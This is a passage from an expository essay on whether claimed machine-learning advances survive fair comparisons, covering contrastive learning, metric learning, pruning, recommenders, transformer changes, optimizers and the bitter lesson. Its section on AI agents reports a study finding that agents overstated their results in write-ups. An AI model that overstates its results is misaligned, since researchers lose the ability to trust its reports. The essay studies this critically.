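2 − 2 cos(prediction, target)

The target's weights follow the online network's slowly, as in MoCo, and gradient descent leaves them alone. BYOL scored 74.3%.

A constant output would bring this loss to zero, so it was surprising that BYOL did not collapse. Grill and colleagues hypothesized that because the target network's updates do not follow the direction that lowers the loss, nothing drives the two networks to the minimum of the loss. They also argued that if the predictor is close to ideal, any extra information in the online representation improves the prediction, so a constant output is an unstable equilibrium.

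SimSiam, published later in 2020, kept the predictor and the one-sided gradient but dropped the slow-moving target, and still did not collapse. Barlow Twins and VICReg, both from 2021, prevent collapse with explicit terms in the loss. These terms are computed across the batch from the separate numbers, or dimensions, that make up a representation. Barlow Twins correlates each dimension in one copy with each dimension in the other, and pushes the correlation towards 1 for matching dimensions and towards 0 for all other pairs. VICReg penalises the distance between the two copies, any dimension whose spread across the batch falls below 1, and covariance between different dimensions. A constant representation has no spread, so the spread penalty rules it out.

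| Method | How it avoids collapse | Linear evaluation on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CPC (2018) | negatives | 48.7% |
| MoCo (2019) | negatives from a queue | 60.6% |
| SimCLR (2020) | negatives from a large batch | 69.3% |
| BYOL (2020) | predictor and slow-moving target | 74.3% |
| VICReg (2021) | variance and covariance penalties | 73.3% |

Much besides the mechanism changed from row to row in the table, so the several points that each new mechanism appears to add may partly have other causes. CPC used a 101-layer network, and the others used a ResNet-50. MoCo trained for 200 epochs, while SimCLR, BYOL and VICReg trained for 1,000. BYOL also used a slightly richer set of augmentations than SimCLR.

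### Two criteria with the same total

By 2021 the field had split between contrastive methods, which compare each image with other images (negatives), and non-contrastive methods, which don't use them. Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that the difference is small for methods like VICReg.

Write the representations of a batch as a table K with a column for each image and a row for each dimension. An idealised contrastive criterion, L_c, takes the dot product of every pair of different columns, squares it and adds up the results, so it is low when different images have unrelated representations. The covariance criterion, L_nc, does the same with the rows, so it is low when different dimensions carry different information. The theorem is

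L_nc + Σ |row|⁴ = L_c + Σ |column|⁴

The proof uses the matrix KᵀK, which contains the dot products of all the columns with each other, and KKᵀ, which contains those of all the rows. The squared entries of KᵀK add up to the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of KᵀKKᵀK. Moving the first factor to the end leaves a trace unchanged, so this equals the trace of KKᵀKKᵀ, which is the sum of the squared entries of KKᵀ. In each matrix, the squared entries off the diagonal make up the criterion, and the diagonal entries are squared lengths, whose squares are the fourth powers in the theorem.

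For example, suppose three images have the representations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which form the columns of a matrix. The columns' dot products are 0, 1 and 1. Squaring these and counting each pair twice gives L_c = 4. The fourth powers of the columns' lengths are 1, 1 and 4, and adding them to L_c gives 10. The rows are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with a dot product of 1, so L_nc = 2. The fourth powers of their lengths are 4 and 4, and adding them to L_nc also gives 10.

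If all columns have the same fixed length and all rows share another, the fourth powers are constant, so lowering one criterion lowers the other by the same amount. Real methods usually fix the lengths in only one direction, so the equivalence is approximate. SimCLR also uses exponentials where L_c uses squares, and BYOL and SimSiam fit the framework only informally.

Garrido and colleagues therefore checked it by experiment, turning VICReg into a contrastive method one step at a time. After 100 epochs of training, the successive versions reached 68.1%, 68.0% and 67.9% accuracy. SimCLR with its original settings scored only 66.3%, which the theory did not predict. With VICReg's larger projection head, a temperature of 0.15 and a new learning rate, SimCLR reached 68.6%, level with VICReg. Part of the old gap came from a bug in popular PyTorch versions of SimCLR, which divided the gradients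 by the number of GPUs.

As with the LSTM, nobody had tuned the old baseline as hard as its successors. The result is more convincing than usual because two of the researchers, Adrien Bardes and Yann LeCun, had helped invent VICReg and had no obvious motive to favor SimCLR. At 1,000 epochs a gap remained, 72.6% against 73.3%. Garrido and colleagues attribute it to the cost of tuning such long runs, which is plausible but untested.

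### Algorithms, augmentations and model size

*Augmentations vs Algorithms* (Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt six methods in one framework and ran every setting with five random seeds. SimCLR, BYOL, MoCo v2 and SwAV, which matches copies of an image through shared clusters, used a ResNet-50. MoCo v3 and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, used ViT-B, a transformer with about three times as many weights. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy with increasingly varied augmentations. Multi-crop, the most varied, adds several small crops of each image to the usual two.

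| Method | Cropping only | SimCLR's augmentations | Multi-crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 43.6% | 68.7% | 71.2% |
| MoCo v2 | 63.2% | 70.8% | 74.1% |
| BYOL | 65.8% | 71.5% | 74.3% |
| SwAV | 21.4% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| MoCo v3 | 65.1% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| DINO | 49.8% | 62.4% | 78.0% |

DINO with multi-crop beats SimCLR with its own augmentations by 9.3 points. Morningstar and colleagues attribute about 5 points of this to augmentations, 2.3 to model size and 2.1 to algorithms, of which 1.8 come from the slow-moving second encoder and 0.3 from the predictor. They conclude that the field has had its own bitter lesson, with varied augmentations and scale mattering more than algorithm design.

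The 5-point gain is an average over the six methods, and DINO inflates it. Moving from SimCLR's augmentations to multi-crop improved DINO by 15.6 points and the other five methods by 2.8 on average. SimCLR gained 2.5 points from multi-crop. It also gained 2.5 points (from 69.5% to 72.0%) from adding a slow-moving encoder and a predictor, in runs with BYOL's augmentations. The evidence for ranking augmentations above algorithms is therefore weaker than the average suggests.

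The finding that the loss matters little has stronger support. MoCo v3, which uses a contrastive loss, reached 78.2% after tuning, the same as DINO's published score. SimCLR and MoCo v2 were within about half a point of each other once both had a predictor and a slow-moving encoder. BYOL was still about two points ahead of them with the same augmentations, so calling all the ResNet methods equivalent overstates the result.

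The same experiments showed which parts of BYOL were essential. Without its predictor, it scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. With the predictor but without the slow-moving target, it averaged 17%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. SimSiam works without such a target, so the low score probably reflects settings chosen for BYOL.

Morningstar and colleagues left out SimSiam, Barlow Twins and VICReg because none of them had clearly raised the record. That choice makes sense for a study of what drove the record up, but it excludes methods whose main contribution was a simpler or different loss.

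### Why images of one class end up together

InfoNCE pushes every other image away, including other images of the same class. Luthra and colleagues explain why this does little harm. They compare the ordinary loss with one that uses labels to leave out negatives of the same class. For C classes of equal size, the two losses differ by at most

log(1 + e²/(C − 1))

which is 0.007 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0.60 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With many classes, a random negative hardly ever belongs to the same one.

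This explanation has two weaknesses. First, the theorem covers a loss without a temperature, which is equivalent to τ = 1. With τ = 0.1, the e² becomes e²⁰ and the bound is too loose to be informative. The researchers' measurements are better support, since the gap did shrink roughly in proportion to 1/C. Second, the bound holds for any division of the images into small classes, including a random one. It shows that contrastive training is compatible with grouping dogs together, but not why it groups dogs rather than random photographs. The reason presumably lies in the network and the augmentations.

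Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the split between contrastive and non-contrastive methods a "sterile dichotomy". They note that theory cannot yet fully explain why the layer before the projection head works better, or why some dimensions of a representation go unused. They also point to DIET, which treats every training image as its own class and trains an ordinary classifier. DIET performs comparably to other methods without a predictor or a one-sided gradient. This suggests that many of the tricks in BYOL and its relatives serve to make one kind of training work, and that other kinds of training lead to similar representations.

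Reizinger and colleagues also criticise the shared test, ImageNet classification. It does not require a network to detect which way an object is facing, so it gives no credit to a representation that records orientation.

### CLIP, text search and DINOv3

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is the most widely used descendant of InfoNCE. It replaces the second copy of each image with the image's caption. In the batch of three, the captions are "a dog", "a wolf" and "a car". One encoder processes the images and another processes the text, and the model learns to match each image with its own caption. A trained CLIP model can sort photographs into categories it never had labels for by comparing each photograph with the written names of the categories.

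*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) traces this line of work. SigLIP replaced the pick-one-of-many loss with a separate yes-or-no classification of each image-text pair. Its successor, SigLIP 2, and the similar Perception Encoder each trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. The largest Perception Encoder returned to SimCLR's use of large batches, with about 131,000 pairs per batch, 32 times SimCLR's default.

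Text search uses the same loss. The positive pair is a question and a passage that answers it, and the other passages in the batch are the negatives. The resulting text embeddings let a search system find relevant passages that share no words with the question.

DINOv3, from Meta, is the leading example of the branch without captions, and most of it is self-distillation rather than contrastive learning. A student network sees small crops of an image and learns to match the output of a teacher network, which sees larger crops and whose weights slowly follow the student's. The output measures how strongly the image resembles each of about 256,000 learned reference points. A second loss trains the student to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. Neither loss uses negatives. A third term, with a weight of 0.1, spreads the representations in groups of 16 images evenly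 apart, so the training still pushes images away from each other, but only as a minor component.

DINOv3 has 6.7 billion weights, six times as many as DINOv2. Its main dataset has 1.689 billion images, selected for balanced coverage from about 17 billion public Instagram images. In shorter test runs, models trained on the final data mixture scored 87.2% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for models trained on the unselected pool. On a test of finding matching photographs of Paris landmarks, they scored 85.9, compared with 63.3. Some of that gain comes from tailoring the data to the tests, since the mixture includes ImageNet's own images, without labels, and images that a search program picked for their resemblance to chosen datasets.

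During long training, linear evaluation on ImageNet failed to detect a decline in segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to an object. ImageNet accuracy kept rising throughout, but the model got worse at segmentation after about 200,000 steps. In the largest model, segmentation performance fell below its early level.

Siméoni and colleagues fixed this with a loss they call Gram anchoring:

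|X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ|²

X_S holds the student's representation of each patch in an image, and X_G holds those of an earlier checkpoint, when the patch representations were still clean. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives the similarities between all pairs of patches. The loss therefore lets each patch's representation change as long as these similarities match the earlier checkpoint's. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps.

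DINOv3 then set records for object detection and segmentation with its weights frozen, beating systems that specialists had adapted to those tasks. It performs about as well as CLIP's descendants on whole-image tasks such as classification. So captions no longer seem necessary for training a good general image encoder, though they are still the way to connect images to language.

### Why this crowd converged

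Hundreds of self-supervised methods came out, about as many as there were named GANs, yet the leading ones ended up sharing most of their parts. A shared test helped, because with one dataset and usually one network, readers could compare scores across laboratories. Real improvements were also easy to tell from luck. Linear evaluation scores rose by 25 points between CPC and BYOL, while the standard deviation between seeds was mostly below one point in Morningstar and colleagues' reruns. Architecture search also had shared datasets, but its researchers were competing over a few tenths of a point on CIFAR-10, about as much as a new seed could change.

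Linear evaluation did not show what had caused the improvements, and researchers usually credited the loss. Morningstar and colleagues found that no single version of the linear evaluation recipe reproduced every method's published score. No one identified the causes until 2022 and 2024, and by then most of the variants already existed.

The code for MoCo, SimCLR and BYOL was all public, which made it easy for later methods to borrow from earlier ones. BYOL took its projection head and most of its augmentations from SimCLR, and its slow-moving encoder from MoCo. DINOv3 uses multi-crop and a balancing step from SwAV. A field that keeps recombining its best parts will tend to arrive at similar systems, but borrowing also spreads mistakes, as the faulty PyTorch versions of SimCLR show.

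The most important reason was probably that the trained encoders were useful to people who did not care which loss had produced them. Anyone can download a trained encoder. Researchers have adapted DINOv2's approach to microscope images of tissue, and Siméoni and colleagues trained a version of DINOv3 on satellite images. These users try an encoder on their own data and drop it if it does badly, which is a harsher test than gaining another point on ImageNet. Capsule networks never faced this test, because few people outside the field needed a network that reads handwritten digits slightly better.

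## Fair comparisons in other crowded subfields

Architecture search, capsule networks, GANs and contrastive learning are famous cases, so they may not be typical. Researchers have run similar comparisons in several less famous subfields, and in most of them the reported gains shrank a great deal or proved impossible to check. Early comparisons of optimizers had similar results, but public contests later identified methods that really were better.

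### Metric learning: a weak baseline copied for years

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can find the nearest matches to a photograph. Its classic loss, the contrastive loss of 2006, works on pairs of images:

[d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

Here d_p is the distance between two images of the same class, d_n is the distance between images of different classes, and [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss reaches zero once matching images are closer than m_pos and non-matching images are farther apart than m_neg. Later losses compare three images at a time or a whole batch, and many papers claimed improvements of more than 100% over the 2006 loss.

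In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested 13 losses on photographs of birds, cars and online products, and also tested one of them with a rule for picking hard examples. They used the same network and augmentations for every loss, and tuned each one automatically for 50 rounds on classes outside the test set. They then averaged ten runs with the best settings. The table shows how often the image nearest to a given one belonged to the same class.

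| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| InfoNCE (here under its earlier name, N-pairs) | 2016 | 66.6% | 81.0% | 74.2% |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3% | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5% | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The 2006 loss scored highest on birds. The best newer losses beat it by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 on products, and the confidence intervals were about half a point or less, so those gains are real. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend as a relatively flat line, which slightly understates the gains, but a relative gain of 4 or 5% is far below 100%. On the stricter measure they prefer, the largest gain on cars was 13%.

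"A Metric Learning Reality Check" traces much of the exaggerated progress in metric learning to a 2016 paper that implemented the older losses badly. That paper used only N/2 pairs from a batch of N images, which for a batch of 32 means 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers copied its low scores instead of rerunning the baseline. Another widely cited paper used a stronger network than its rivals had, and most papers tuned on the test set. CosFace and ArcFace, two losses from face recognition, did about as well as any other, but metric learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons.

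### Pruning: 81 papers that nobody could rank

Pruning deletes weights from a trained network to make it smaller or faster. The usual method scores each weight, often by its magnitude, deletes the lowest-scoring ones, and trains the rest a little longer. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected 81 papers but could not determine which method was best.

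The pruning papers used 49 datasets and 132 architectures in 195 combinations, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with just one. The papers also disagreed on basic quantities. Three of them put the number of operations needed by AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning era, at 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion respectively.

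Blalock and colleagues then pruned over 800 networks with their own software, ShrinkBench, and found that the ranking of simple methods depended on choices that papers treated as details. Deleting the smallest weights anywhere in the network gave better accuracy than deleting an equal share from every layer when the networks compared were the same size, but worse accuracy when they needed the same amount of arithmetic. Starting from a different trained copy of the same architecture could also change which method appeared better. In one extreme setting, two random seeds gave accuracies of 88% and 61%.

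The news summary *Running Fast, Standing Still* presents this as proof that pruning had not improved in a decade. The actual finding was that nobody could tell whether it had, which is a weaker claim but perhaps more embarrassing for a research field. Some results did hold up. Pruning works, and at high compression many methods beat deleting weights at random, though switching to a better architecture usually helps more. Three years later, a follow-up paper was still titled *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023).

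### Recommenders that lost to a list of popular items

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural networks for recommending items to users. They asked the papers' authors for missing code and data, waited 30 days, and got 7 of the 18 working. They tuned each simple baseline with 35 trials. Most baselines were nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend items that similar users chose, or items similar to those the user already chose.

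Simple baselines often did better than 6 of the 7 neural methods. On one dataset, a method called CMN placed the right item in its top five 42% of the time, while a list of the most popular items, identical for every user, did so 54% of the time.

Another method, SpectralCF, beat the best baseline by 50% on the test data its authors had published. That data contained far more of the popular items than a random split would. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data randomly, as the SpectralCF paper described, SpectralCF found 18.4% of the relevant items and the popularity list 18.5%. They asked SpectralCF's authors about the difference and received no explanation.

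The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple baselines by 10 to 20%. It found a slightly larger share of the relevant items than a tuned linear model from 2011 (26.3% against 25.5%), but the two had almost the same ranking score, the measure used for tuning. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

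Only the baselines got fresh tuning, but this does not seem a strong objection because the neural methods used the settings their inventors had reported as best for the same datasets. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call the result "phantom progress" and partly blame the habit of comparing neural methods only with each other. A 2017 method had become a common baseline for newer papers, although the 2011 linear model beat it on a standard set of film ratings.

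### Changes to the transformer, and the few that transferred

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase at Google, keeping the hyperparameters fixed. They measured how well each version filled in missing text and how well it did on several language tasks, including the SuperGLUE comprehension tests.

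| Version | Final loss (lower is better) | SuperGLUE | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline transformer | 1.838 | 71.7 | 223 million |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.0 | 223 million |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.5 | 223 million |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 74.6 | 648 million |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 73.7 | 217 million |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 70.1 | 84 million |

SwiGLU changes the feed-forward part of each layer to multiply two linear functions of the input, after passing one through a smooth curve. RMSNorm is a simpler way to rescale the signals inside the network. Both are small changes that add no weights. gpt-oss-120B uses a mixture of experts. The Evolved Transformer came out of an architecture search and did worse than the baseline on most measures.

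Most of the other changes did not help. Those that did were minor edits, made the model larger or slower, or were first developed in the same codebase. The last group gives some reason to suspect that methods have an advantage in their original codebase that disappears elsewhere. The team also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and the six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

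Fixed hyperparameters may have disadvantaged changes that need their own settings. To test this, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. Its early loss fell from 2.40 to 2.27, still worse than the baseline's 2.18.

By 2026 SwiGLU was part of the baseline that newer ideas had to beat. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer changes in a model with 1.2 billion weights and scored each on 12 language benchmarks. Six beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations. With 19 tests, some could do so by luck, so the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Two changes remained significant. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train in a model with 3 billion weights on all three random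 seeds.

Softpick, the one method that passed the correction, sets small attention weights to exactly zero and gained 0.9 points. That result is less secure than it looks, because the correction treats the noise as known when it was estimated from only three baseline runs. When Zhao and colleagues compared three Softpick runs directly with the three baseline runs, the p-value was 0.0053. Multiplying by 19 gives 0.10, which would not pass. Softpick may well help, but these runs don't establish that it does.

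Their results also show that validation loss can be a misleading proxy for benchmark performance. Replacing the usual attention formula with a sigmoid raised the validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points.

### Optimizers: from "enough" to Muon

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The most popular one, Adam, dates from 2014 and changes each weight by

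−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m a running average of that weight's gradient, v a running average of the squared gradient, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Weights with large and small gradients therefore move by similar amounts.

In *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig listed more than a hundred optimizers for deep learning. They tested 15 of the most popular on eight problems, with four learning-rate schedules and tuning budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 runs, which took 53,760 training runs in total. No optimizer was clearly best, and newer methods did not consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning one. They concluded that "there are now enough optimizers" and asked for structurally new methods instead of small variations.

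The optimizer comparison used small problems (the longest took five and a half hours on an old GPU), and its 15 popular optimizers did not include the type that later did well, so it is not a clear parallel to the 2017 comparison of GAN losses.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) blamed stalled progress on the lack of a convincing way to compare methods, and proposed a contest, AlgoPerf. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues report the first round, which had 18 entries from 10 teams, in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025). An entry's score depends on how quickly it trains each of eight networks to a set quality on identical machines. In the main division, entrants state in advance which hyperparameter ranges to search. The organisers draw five settings from those ranges and record the time of the fastest successful run. They do this five times and take the median.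 Entries must also train held-out variants of most of the networks, and an entry that fails on a variant loses its score for the original network.

Distributed Shampoo won, training on average 28% faster than a tuned relative of Adam. Adam rescales each weight separately, whereas Shampoo treats a layer's weights as a matrix and rescales combinations of its rows and columns. The 28% is approximate, because the organisers counted every failed run as finishing at the time limit, and Shampoo failed to train one of the eight networks reliably. It won because it was dependable, though it was the fastest on only two of the networks.

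The NanoGPT speedrun is a much cheaper contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that 77 records since May 2024 have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4, which works out to about 4% per record. A 4% gain over some old baseline in an ordinary paper means very little, but each speedrun record has to improve on a recipe that already contains the earlier ones.

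The main change the contests made is that entrants no longer choose the baseline or decide how hard to tune it, and people who want the old method to win can enter it themselves. Methods also differ more in time to a fixed target than in final accuracy, which is similar for many of them.

The speedrun also produced Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Muon takes M, the running average of the gradient for a whole weight matrix, and factors it as

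M = U S Vᵀ

The diagonal of S holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the update pushes in each direction. Muon uses U Vᵀ as the update, which sets every singular value to 1, so a direction with strength 10 and one with strength 0.1 get equal steps. The exact factorisation takes too long to compute at every step, so Muon approximates U Vᵀ by repeated matrix multiplication. In the simplest version, each pass turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Very small values need many more passes.

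*MuonAll* (2025) reports that the company Moonshot AI scaled up Muon by adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and adjusting the update size for each group of weights. It then trained a 16-billion-weight model on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Muon is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, the standard version of Adam, and lists Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with Muon.

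Adoption by companies that pay for the compute is good evidence for a method, but it is not a fair comparison, because nobody trains a flagship model twice to compare methods. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese language models, calls the evidence from large deployments "anecdotal". The team adopted Muon after a pilot that measured how steady the gradients were, an indirect measure. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes fast early progress that slows late in training, and treats the choice between Muon and AdamW as unsettled.

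### Why these comparisons give no failure rate

People run these comparisons where they already suspect a problem, so even taken together they can't show that most machine learning papers report noise. Musgrave and colleagues list earlier critical studies of image classification, information retrieval, pruning, recommenders and GANs, but there seems to be no matching list of subfields where the claims held up. A study that confirms earlier results is harder to publish, for the same reason that negative results are.

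Even the most systematic study here has this problem. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues took every relevant paper from their four conferences, but they chose the subfield after others had found weak baselines in neighbouring ones. They could test only 7 of the 18 papers, and the 11 without usable code or data may have been worse. Zhao and colleagues say their set of changes is neither a census nor a random sample. To estimate a rate for the whole field, researchers would have to draw papers at random from a large conference and rerun each one with equal tuning.

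### Whether AI agents make the checks cheap

Much of the work in such a project is engineering, such as getting old code to run, which AI agents are good at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of compute on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. This weakness matters less in a fair comparison, where people have already decided what question to ask.

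A bigger worry is that agents may overstate their results. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and that the agents' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully match it.

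An agent used to check other people's papers hardly needs to be inventive, but overstating a result defeats the purpose. One partial remedy is to copy AlgoPerf and have the organisers compute the scores with code the agent cannot change. Somebody would still have to check that the agent had tuned the baseline properly.

Agents also make it easier to produce lucky variants. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent run by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training code in two days and kept about 20. If none of the 700 had any real effect and the threshold for keeping a change had been two standard deviations, about 16 would have passed by chance. Karpathy says the changes are real and add up. Together they cut training time by about 11%, which is better evidence than 20 separate small gains. METR (2026), which evaluates AI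 systems, warns that reports of AI contributions to research are biased towards successes.

Agents do not make the compute cheaper. Scoring the AlgoPerf entries took 49,240 hours on machines with eight GPUs, or about 45 GPU-years. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on an optimizer version of the speedrun 153 times, using eight GPUs per run for up to eight days. It has no strong conviction that methods found this way would work in larger models. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues needed far less compute. Its 26 or so runs at 1.2 billion weights took about 16 hours each on eight chips, or roughly 140 days in total on one chip. Cheap engineering should help most with checks of that size and with the much smaller ones in metric learning or recommendation.

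## Whether scalability predicts which booms last

A fair comparison can show that a method was no better than its baseline, but usually only after hundreds of papers have built on the method. Researchers choosing what to work on need to know earlier. The most popular early sign that a method will last is scalability, the degree to which it keeps improving as computation and data grow.

### The bitter lesson

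The best-known argument for scalability is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that in 70 years of AI research "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin, because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Computing power seems fixed during a single research project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. Over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

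He gives four examples:

- **Chess:** the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game.
- **Go:** the same thing happened 20 years later, when search combined with learning from self-play made the earlier hand-built knowledge irrelevant.
- **Speech:** in a 1970s competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods that did far more computation beat entries built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.
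- **Vision:** early programs searched for edges or other features that people had designed. Deep networks keep only convolution and a few kinds of invariance, and work much better.

Sutton's two general methods are search and learning. He also warns that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and build in only methods that can discover such things. This warning applies directly to capsule networks.

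### Brooks's reply, and the case of language models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He thinks deep learning still needs human ingenuity, but in different parts of the work. Convolution, for example, builds in the human knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and a network that had to learn this would need many times more computation. People also design the architecture, the training procedure and the labelled data. Brooks would therefore judge a method by all the resources it uses, including human effort and energy.

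Brooks is right about convolution, which Sutton's essay lists among the things modern networks keep. But Sutton doesn't explain which built-in assumptions are harmless. Brooks's claim that ever more expensive training was not a sustainable way to make progress has held up less well. Developers have spent far more since 2019, and their systems have improved greatly.

In a post, Brown University's computer vision lab (2026) accepts that the lesson has held in vision but suggests that the type of data also matters. The 3D generator TRELLIS was trained on fewer than a million 3D objects, while DINOv3 was trained on 1.7 billion ordinary images. The lab says this apparent efficiency still needs to be measured properly.

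Many people cite Sutton's essay as a reason to scale up large language models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about this in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. Sutton agreed that the models use massive computation, but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. In 2026, on Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example. He also said he has nothing against fancy algorithms as long as they scale with computation.

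Others draw different conclusions from the same facts. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* separates a soft reading of Sutton's essay (methods that rely on computation have historically beaten methods that rely on human knowledge) from a hard one (scale is all you need). It suggests that language models work because of the scale of human data as well as computation. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* argues against Sutton that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation, which a system learning from scratch would have to repeat.

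The lesson needs to be more precise before anyone can test it, since even its author can count the most successful AI method of the decade both for and against it. A reasonable version is that a method will last if it has little built-in knowledge of the task and its results improve with more computation.

### The prediction on four booms

Capsule networks fit this version best. Hinton built the concepts of parts, wholes and viewpoints into their design. These concepts are close to the things on Sutton's list, and adding capsule layers made the networks worse.

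Contrastive learning also fits, though less neatly. It needs no labels, and its descendants have trained on billions of images. But Brooks could point to the augmentations, which are changes that people know do not alter what a photograph shows. In the reruns by Morningstar and colleagues, SimCLR scored 25 points higher with its full set of augmentations than with cropping alone, and that gain came from human knowledge.

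The networks behind most current AI are fairly plain transformers that people designed and then made larger. Architecture search should have done better, since it relied on search and learning, and the 2016 version spent a huge amount of computation on replacing human designers. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures over a wide range of sizes, including the Evolved Transformer, which a search program had designed. The Evolved Transformer roughly matched the plain transformer at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones. At the largest size, the plain transformer had the lower loss (1.49 against 1.55) and used about a tenth less arithmetic, though it had more weights.

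A defender of the lesson can answer that the search spaces contained so much human design that this was never really a general method. That is fair for cell-based spaces, where people had chosen both the operations and the wiring. But a more basic problem remains. The essay recommends both searching for a better network and training a bigger one, without saying which will work better when they compete for a laboratory's GPUs.

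GANs also count against the prediction. A generator and a discriminator learn from data with little built-in knowledge, and BigGAN showed in 2018 that more weights and larger batches gave better images. Diffusion models still replaced GANs. Both methods are general and scale, but diffusion models train more stably.

### Rival predictors

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) offers a different explanation for why ideas succeed. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors (CPUs) were bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. The field took off after researchers began using GPUs, which companies had developed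 for graphics. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker draws on Barham and Isard's experience to suggest that capsule networks may be a modern example of an idea held back by hardware. She cautions that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the concern to generative AI, where chips tuned for transformers may hold back alternatives such as diffusion models for text.

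Hardware fit is only partly luck, however. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Inventors can also adapt their methods to existing chips. Muon's developers, for example, approximated its update with matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well.

Three other predictors are worth testing. The first is how simple the recipe is. Simplicity is hard to define, but the number of settings a newcomer must try before training works is a usable proxy. The second is whether the method still beats the old one after someone tunes the old one properly. The third is how famous the proposer is, since people may follow a well-known researcher or laboratory into an idea they would otherwise ignore.

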